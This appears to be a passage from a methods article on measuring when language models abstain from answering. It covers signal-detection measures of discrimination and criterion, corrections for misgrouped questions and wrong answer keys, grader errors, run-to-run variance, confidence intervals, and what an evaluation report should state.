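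These errors are real in the sense that a model better able to distinguish the questions it can answer from those it can't would have avoided them. But they result from poor discrimination, and no other abstention threshold would have improved the model's decisions given the information it had.

Suppose another model can also answer 60 of the 100 questions, but is 90% confident on those and 70% confident on the rest. If told to answer whenever it is more than 50% confident, it answers everything, scores 20 and has a J of zero, just like the first model. But this model's confidence perfectly separates the questions it can answer from those it can't. It answers the other 40 only because its confidence on them is inflated above the threshold. If it answered only when its confidence was above 80%, it would score 60 and make no errors.

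The four counts can't separate these two models, because neither ever abstains. The Refusal Index can't either, since the published code returns zero for any model that never abstains. The evaluator has to collect the models' confidence or use a prompt that makes them abstain on some questions.

Signal detection theory can separate how well a model distinguishes questions it can answer from those it can't, called discrimination, from how readily it abstains, called the criterion. Psychologists use the theory to study how people decide whether they have noticed a faint sound or light. H is the abstention rate on questions beyond the model's ability, and F is the rate on those within it. The function z converts a rate into standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Discrimination is d′ = z(H) − z(F), and the criterion is c = −½ × [z(H)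 + z(F)]. A positive c means that the model leans towards answering.

Model A has a d′ of 1.16 and a c of 0.61, while B has a d′ of 0.36 and a c of 0.50. They lean towards answering to a similar degree, so they differ mainly in discrimination. For GPT-5 mini with the plain "I don't know" prompt, d′ is 1.08 and c is −0.62, which indicates heavy caution. At the same discrimination, a better placed criterion would raise J from 0.345 to about 0.41. The confidence filter reached a J of 0.482, so the plain prompt produced both too much caution and worse discrimination than the filter.

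"Too much caution" here means only that J would be higher with less caution, which a user may still want. Out of 1,000 questions, the plain prompt gave about 64 wrong answers and the confidence filter about 182. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer incurs a penalty set by the threshold, the plain prompt scores higher at any threshold above about 0.57. At 0.7, it scores about 77 and the filter about −43, although the filter could score higher by showing fewer answers.

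Studies of agents, which are models that carry out tasks as well as answer questions, have found that the criterion (c) can change while discrimination (d′) stays much the same. *AgentAbstain* (2026) measured both on tasks with fixed labels for whether the agent should act. Between two generations of DeepSeek models, d′ rose only slightly, from 1.27 to 1.32, but c rose from 0.49 to 0.76, so the newer model acted more readily. Across all the models tested, d′ ranged from 0.99 for GPT-4o to 2.06 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

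Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, show how a single score can hide the difference. On a test of whether to use a tool, Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini had nearly the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on each kind of case, so for abstention it equals the honesty score. Gemma rarely used the tool even when it should have, whereas Phi used it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have. The researchers also shifted the criterion by altering the models' internal activity. One Mistral model's tool use rose from 37% to 55% of cases, while its accuracy fell by about three percentage points.

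Dong and colleagues caution that a criterion calculated from yes-or-no labels depends on the mix of examples in a benchmark and can't be compared across benchmarks. The problem is probably worse with ability groups, which contain different questions for each model even on the same benchmark. The criterion also doesn't determine where the threshold should be, since that depends on how serious the errors are.

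A simple check is to compare p* with the model's accuracy when it is forced to answer the questions it declined. If that accuracy is higher than p*, the model would have scored higher by answering them all. When p* is 0.4, B abstained too much, because it could get 50% of its declined questions right. A could get only 20% right, so its abstentions were worthwhile as a group, though some may still have been mistakes.

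With a confidence value for each question, the evaluator can estimate the model's own threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* does this by fitting a logistic curve to the probability of abstaining. The simplest form is σ(β₀ + β₁ × confidence), where σ converts any number into a probability. The threshold is −β₀/β₁, the confidence at which the model is equally likely to answer or abstain, and 1/|β₁| measures how gradual the change is. If β₀ is 6 and β₁ is −10, the threshold is 60%, and the model abstains 73% of the time at 50% confidence and 27% of the time at 70%. The method needs a fair number of abstentions, so the paper excludes Llama 3.1 70B, which abstained on only 4% of questions.

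Two studies suggest that badly placed thresholds are common. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models the penalty for a wrong answer and varied it from 0.1 to 100 points. The models almost never abstained, even when they should have answered only if more than 90% sure. The researchers then withheld every answer whose stated confidence was below the right threshold. On a very hard exam with penalties of 10 or more, this raised all ten models' average scores, adjusted for the size of the penalty. GPT-5 mini's score rose from −0.537 to −0.087.

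Wang and colleagues take this to confirm that the models often have useful confidence estimates but don't use them. The results are good evidence that the models answered too often, but weaker evidence that their confidence was informative. Always abstaining would have scored zero, and all ten models scored below that even with the correct threshold. GPT-5 nano came closest, at −0.004, but its average confidence was only 51%, so the rule must have withheld nearly all its answers.

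Zong and colleagues found something similar when they changed the rewards announced to GPT-5 mini, apparently without the five principles. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 moves the answer threshold from 0.7 to 0.994, so error capture should have risen sharply, but it fell slightly, from 0.481 to 0.474. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40, far above the reward for a right answer, had more effect, increasing error capture to 0.776. Even then, the model gave 67.7% of its right answers, although it would have earned more by abstaining on every question.

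### Which measure answers which question

A developer checking whether training improved a model's knowledge of its limits needs a measure of discrimination, while someone choosing a model for a medical helpline needs the score at the right threshold. The table gives the measure for each question, with the values for models A and B.

| What the evaluator wants to know | Measure | Model A | Model B |
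|---|---|---|---|
| How many of the answers it could give does the model withhold? | Abstention rate within ability (over-conservativeness, or 1 − retention) | 11.8% | 25.0% |
| How many of its errors does it withhold? | Abstention rate beyond ability (error capture; prudence is similar) | 49.0% | 37.5% |
| How many of its abstentions were unnecessary? | Accuracy of forced answers | 20% | 50% |
| How well does it choose what to decline at its present level of caution? | J, or honesty on another scale | 0.37 | 0.125 |
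| How well does it recognise its likely errors, whatever its caution? | Refusal Index | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| | d′ | 1.16 | 0.36 |
| Does abstaining help in a use with p* = 0.5? | Score minus the score for answering everything | +180 | 0 |
| Which model is better for that use? | Total score at p* | 200 | 200 |

A looks better than B on every measure of abstention, but their total scores in the last row are tied because the total also depends on what each model can answer. At a threshold of 0.8 they are still tied, at −550, and a user with that threshold shouldn't rely on either model.

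J is most useful for comparing prompts or training methods at the same coverage, as Zong and colleagues did with the confidence filter. If coverage differs, a higher J may only mean that one method's caution is closer to the level that maximises J. The Refusal Index and d′ are better suited to comparing methods with different coverage, but both rely on the assumption that the hidden scores are normally distributed. The evaluator can test this assumption by repeating the first pass with a more cautious prompt and checking whether the value changes.

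The four counts behind the table take up little space in a published evaluation, and readers can calculate every measure in the table from them once they have chosen a threshold. If an evaluation reports only an honesty score or Refusal Index, readers can't recover the counts and would have to rerun the test to use a different threshold.

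## Checking how errors in the grouping change the result

Every measure built on the four counts assumes that each question is in the right group. Some questions end up in the wrong one because of a wrong answer key, a grading mistake or bad luck in the sampling. If a model abstains on 10% of the questions it can answer and 70% of those it can't, but 15% of each measured group belongs in the other, its measured abstention rates will be wrong. The rate for the group it can supposedly answer is 0.85 × 10% + 0.15 × 70%, or 19%, and the rate for the other group is 0.85 × 70% + 0.15 × 10%, or 61%. The difference shrinks from 60 percentage points to 42, so the model seems worse at recognising its limits than it is.

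The general rule follows from the same sums. Let a be the true abstention rate within ability and b the true rate beyond it. Let e be the share of the measured within-ability group that belongs in the other group, and f the share of the measured beyond-ability group that does. Then

- measured rate within ability = (1 − e)a + eb
- measured rate beyond ability = (1 − f)b + fa
- measured difference = (1 − e − f)(b − a).

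Misgrouping therefore multiplies the true difference by 1 minus the sum of the two misgrouped shares. An evaluator who knows both shares can recover the true difference by dividing the measured difference by this factor, which here gives 0.42 / 0.70 = 0.60.

Both shares are fractions of the measured groups, so the same error rate usually affects a larger share of the smaller group. Suppose a model can answer 900 of 1,000 questions, and the evaluator misplaces 10% of each true group. The measured beyond-ability group then has 90 questions that belong there and 90 that don't. Half of that group and about 1% of the other are misplaced, so the factor is 0.49, and a true difference of 0.60 would appear as 0.29.

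### When misgrouping depends on abstention

The formula assumes that, among questions that truly belong in the same group, the model abstains as often on the misgrouped ones as on the rest. This assumption often fails because borderline questions are the hardest to group and the ones on which a capable model is most likely to abstain.

Suppose a model can answer 100 of 200 questions, abstains on 10 of those, and abstains on 70 of the 100 it can't answer. The evaluator puts 15 questions from each group in the other, all close to the cut-off, and the model abstains on six of each 15. Because the two misplaced sets contain equal numbers of abstentions, the measured abstention rates still match the true rates of 10% and 70%. If the evaluator applied the correction anyway, the difference between the rates would rise from 0.60 to 0.86.

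Misgrouping can also make a model look better than it is. If the evaluator counts abstentions among the samples as wrong answers, the 10 questions the model declined unnecessarily may all end up in the beyond-ability group. The model would then appear to abstain on 0% (0 of 90) of the questions it can answer and 73% (80 of 110) of those it can't.

Measuring the errors is safer than assuming a pattern. The evaluator can draw 100 questions at random from each group, check their reference answers by hand, and ask the model each question 100 more times without the option to abstain. This shows how many of these questions were in the wrong group and how often the model had abstained on them, so the evaluator can recalculate both rates without the formula's assumption.

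A test that takes less work is to add errors on purpose. *LUCID* (2026), which corrects the biases of language models that check reasoning step by step, uses 1,000 labelled steps to estimate those biases. The researchers flipped 5% or 10% of the labels at random, and separately changed 10% of the labels on sound calculations to "unsound", as an overly strict annotator might. The estimated biases changed in size, but their order from largest to smallest stayed the same. The errors had a larger effect on the correction. With clean labels, it cut the gap between the checker's judgments and the reference from 7.8 percentage points to 1.9, but with 10% noise it cut the gap only to 6.6.

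The evaluator can move a random 10% of the questions in each group to the other group and recalculate the abstention rates, then repeat the test with the 10% closest to the cut-off. If the ranking of two models changes in either test, the grouping isn't accurate enough to separate them.

### Wrong reference answers

When a reference answer is wrong, a question that the model can answer usually ends up in the beyond-ability group. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) puts MMLU's error rate at 6.49%, based on 14 experts' checks of 100 questions from each of the benchmark's 57 subjects. In virology, the worst subject, 33% of the questions had a wrong reference answer, 14% were unclear and 4% had more than one right answer.

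Ten leading models scored between 55% and 60% on all the virology questions, and between 86% and 93% on only the sound ones. These figures imply that about nine in ten of Llama 3.1 405B's apparent failures were on faulty questions. An evaluator using the original answer key would have excused the model for abstaining on nearly all of them.

A given number of wrong answer keys distorts the grouping more when the model is stronger. Suppose 60 of 1,000 keys are wrong, in the same proportion among easy and hard questions, and the model's reply never matches a wrong key. If the model can answer 500 questions, 30 of them are wrongly grouped with the 500 it can't answer and make up about 6% of the group measured as beyond its ability. If it can answer 900, 54 of them are wrongly grouped with the other 100 and make up about 35% of that group.

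Wrong answer keys occasionally cause the opposite error. In professional law and formal logic, some models matched the key at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones. Gema and colleagues suggest the models may have memorised those questions in training. A model that repeats a memorised wrong answer will appear to know the subject.

Short factual questions have similar problems. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) checked 1,218 SimpleQA questions against several sources and removed 145 that were ambiguous or had conflicting answers. They had selected for questions that strong models got wrong, so the proportion is probably lower in SimpleQA as a whole. They also gave numerical answers an acceptable range. For example, the reference answer for the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019 is 8,282. The original grader marked 8,333 as wrong, but it falls within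 the new range. Adding ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same questions.

A second annotator doesn't catch every error. In *KoSimpleQA*, Ko, Chae and colleagues (2025) collected 1,501 questions about Korea and had workers from two companies check each other's. That check removed more than a fifth of the questions, but researchers still rejected 226 of the remaining 1,164, often because a question was ambiguous or its answer could change over time.

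Automatic checks miss many errors too. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) tested several warning signs on 373 MMLU questions, nine of which experts had marked as flawed. Each sign identified two to four of the nine. The researchers recommend using the signs only to decide which questions people should review first. Newer benchmarks are also not necessarily independent of older ones. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found mistakes from GSM8K and MMLU-Pro copied unchanged into later benchmarks, sometimes in many variants of the same question.

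The evaluator should start with questions on which the model keeps giving the same answer but the key gives another, and look these up in at least two independent sources. This only finds questions wrongly grouped as ones the model can't answer, so the evaluator should also check a random sample of questions the model appears to have answered correctly.

### Replies that the grader misreads

A grader must decide whether a reply is right, wrong or an abstention, and hedged replies make this difficult. Ko and colleagues found that the original SimpleQA instructions led the grader, GPT-4o, to count too many replies as abstentions. These included replies that named the wrong person, gibberish, and false claims that no records existed. On one model's replies, the grader's labels matched those of human experts only 75.27% of the time when deciding whether a reply was an abstention or a wrong answer.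 Adding examples of these mistakes to the instructions raised agreement to 97.58%.

Mistaking wrong answers for abstentions makes the model look more cautious than it is. Suppose a model abstains on 200 of the 400 questions beyond its ability and answers the other 200 wrongly. If the grader counts 40 of those wrong answers as abstentions, the abstention rate on these questions rises from 50% to 60%. The rate on questions within the model's ability hardly changes, because the model gets few of them wrong. This grading error therefore widens the gap between the two rates rather than narrowing it.

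Graders also need a rule for replies that reasonable people would classify differently. Haas and colleagues count "I cannot find any information" as an abstention, while Ko and colleagues count a false claim that there are no clear records as a wrong answer. A reply such as "I can find no clear record of this" could fall under either rule. Haas and colleagues also count a reply that lists several possible answers as an abstention unless it settles on one. Otherwise a model could get credit by listing guesses until one was right.

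Haas and colleagues found such replies by grading each reply ten times, with the grader's temperature set high, and reading those on which the grades disagreed most. An evaluator can do the same, or use a different model as a second grader and have a person settle the disagreements. Repeated grading won't reveal a mistake that the grader makes every time, so a person should also read a random sample of the replies on which the grades agree. Models hedge in different ways, so the sample should include replies from every model in the comparison.

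### One run of the test

Even with perfect grading, a model's abstention rate may change from run to run. Ko and colleagues ran each model three times with different random seeds. On an English translation of their 938 questions, Llama 3.1 70B abstained an average of 40.5% of the time, with a standard deviation of 9.8 percentage points. The standard deviation for its share of right answers was only 2.3 points. If abstentions varied independently from question to question, the abstention rate would have a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points, so something must have made the model more or less likely to abstain throughout a run.

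Most of the other models varied much less, many by under one point. An evaluator can't tell from a single run how much a model varies. Three runs are enough to reveal variation as large as Llama's, though not to measure it precisely.

### Using the same reply to group and to score

In the two-pass method, when the model answers a question, the evaluator uses that reply both to decide whether the model can answer the question and to judge whether it was right to try. Pan and colleagues group answered questions this way. The method can then credit a model for distinguishing questions it can answer from those it can't, when it is really distinguishing its good attempts from its bad ones.

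Suppose a model has an expected accuracy of 50% on each of 100 questions and always notices when an attempt has failed. In the first pass, it answers 50 questions correctly and declines the other 50. When forced to try those again, it gets 25 right. Grouping the questions by these replies gives an abstention rate of 33% within its ability (25 of 75) and 100% beyond it (25 of 25), a difference of 0.67. If the grouping instead used fresh forced replies to all 100 questions, about half of the answered questions and half of the declined ones would count as within its ability, and the difference would be about zero. Noticing a failed attempt is useful to the user, but this model had no difference in ability to recognise, because all 100 questions are equally hard for it.

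The remedy is to group every question, including the answered ones, by forced replies that are not used in the scoring. If that is too much work, the evaluator can do it for a random sample of the answered questions and see how many change group.

Pan and colleagues report evidence that few questions would change groups under a different prompt. When a model answered the same question under two of their prompts, both answers were right or both were wrong over 90% of the time. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because many of their models got most questions wrong. Two unrelated answers that are each right 10% of the time would both be right or both be wrong 82% of the time.

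The cut-off raises a similar problem. An evaluator who tries ten cut-offs and reports the one with the largest difference will make the model look better than it is, so the evaluator should set the cut-off before looking at the abstentions.

### Comparing models whose groups differ

Two models rarely have the same groups. The evaluator can judge each model on its own groups, or judge both on only the questions that both can answer and those that neither can, and this choice can reverse which model scores better.

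Suppose a strong model can answer 800 of 1,000 questions and a weak model can answer 500. Both can answer 480 of the questions, only the strong model can answer 320, only the weak model can answer 20, and neither can answer 180.

| Abstentions on questions beyond ability | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| In the model's own group | 140 of 200 (70%) | 240 of 500 (48%) |
| Among questions neither can answer | 126 of 180 (70%) | 144 of 180 (80%) |

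When each model is judged on its own group, the strong model seems better at declining what it can't answer, but the two groups contain different questions. The strong model's group consists mostly of questions that neither model can answer, and these may be so obscure that any model would tend to abstain. The weak model's group also contains 320 questions that the strong model can answer. The weak model abstains on only 96 of these, perhaps because they look familiar enough to prompt a guess.

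Using only shared questions removes the difference, and the weak model comes out ahead. But it leaves out the 320 questions that account for most of the weak model's missed abstentions, and users will still ask it questions like those. The own-group figures are more useful for predicting how often each model will mislead its users, while the shared-question figures are more useful for comparing the two models' behavior. A report should give both, with the number of questions behind each.

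Misgrouping can also reverse the ranking of two models if it affects one more than the other. If one model has a true difference of 0.60 and 15% of each of its groups is misgrouped, its measured difference is 0.42. A second model with a true difference of 0.50 and 5% of each group misgrouped has a measured difference of 0.45, so it appears better.

The total score at a given answer threshold doesn't use the groups, so misgrouping can't affect it, although wrong answer keys and grading errors still can. Ravikumar notes that it ranks models fairly even when their coverage differs, because it counts every question. But it can't replace the groups, because it combines how much a model knows with how well it abstains.

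### Intervals for small groups

A strong model has few questions in its beyond-ability group, so chance can greatly affect the abstention rate measured on them. Suppose a model abstains on 20 of 40 such questions. The standard error is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 40, or 0.079. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 15 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 35% to 65%. Halving the margin requires four times as many questions.

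If the same model abstains on 10% of 400 questions it can answer, the difference between the rates is 0.40, with a margin of error of about 0.16. Correcting for misgrouping divides both numbers by the same factor. With a factor of 0.7, the difference becomes 0.57 and the margin 0.23, before accounting for uncertainty in the factor itself.

The simple formula fails when the rate is near 0% or 100%. If the model abstains on none of the 40 questions, the formula gives a margin of zero, even though the result is compatible with a true rate as high as 9%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, handles such cases correctly.

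Models that seldom abstain cause the same difficulty when the evaluator estimates the share of abstentions that were unnecessary. On the 1,000 questions of SimpleQA Verified, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 11, GPT-5 declined 54 and Claude Opus 4 declined 645. If each model got half of its declined questions right when forced to answer them, the margins of error would be about 30, 13 and 4 percentage points.

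For more complicated measures, the evaluator can use the bootstrap, as Pan and colleagues do for the Refusal Index. The evaluator draws questions at random from the test, with repeats allowed, until the new set is as large as the original, then recalculates the measure. After this has been done 1,000 times, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. To compare two models, the evaluator should score both on the same drawn questions each time and record the difference.

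These intervals assume that the questions are independent. SimpleQA contains 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and a model that abstains on one of them will probably abstain on many others. They carry less information than 119 unrelated questions, so the evaluator should remove near-duplicates or resample them as a block. The intervals also don't account for wrong answer keys or a biased grader, because resampling doesn't remove those errors.

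### What a report should state

A reader can judge a verdict on a model's abstention only if the report states:

- the model's exact version, the temperature, the reasoning budget and the full prompts, both with and without the option to abstain
- which questions the evaluator removed or corrected, and why
- how many replies decided each question's group, whether the model could abstain in them, and how the evaluator counted any abstentions
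- whether the replies used for grouping were separate from those used for scoring
- the cut-off between the groups, the answer threshold behind it, and whether the evaluator chose them before seeing the results
- the number of questions answered and declined in each group, with an interval for each rate
- how many reference answers someone checked, how they chose them, and how many were wrong
- the grader's instructions, and how often it agreed with people in telling abstentions from wrong answers, for each model
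- how much the abstention rate varied between runs
- the estimated share of each group that is wrong, and the results after regrouping
- for a comparison, how many questions both models can answer, only one can, and neither can, with each model's abstentions in each set
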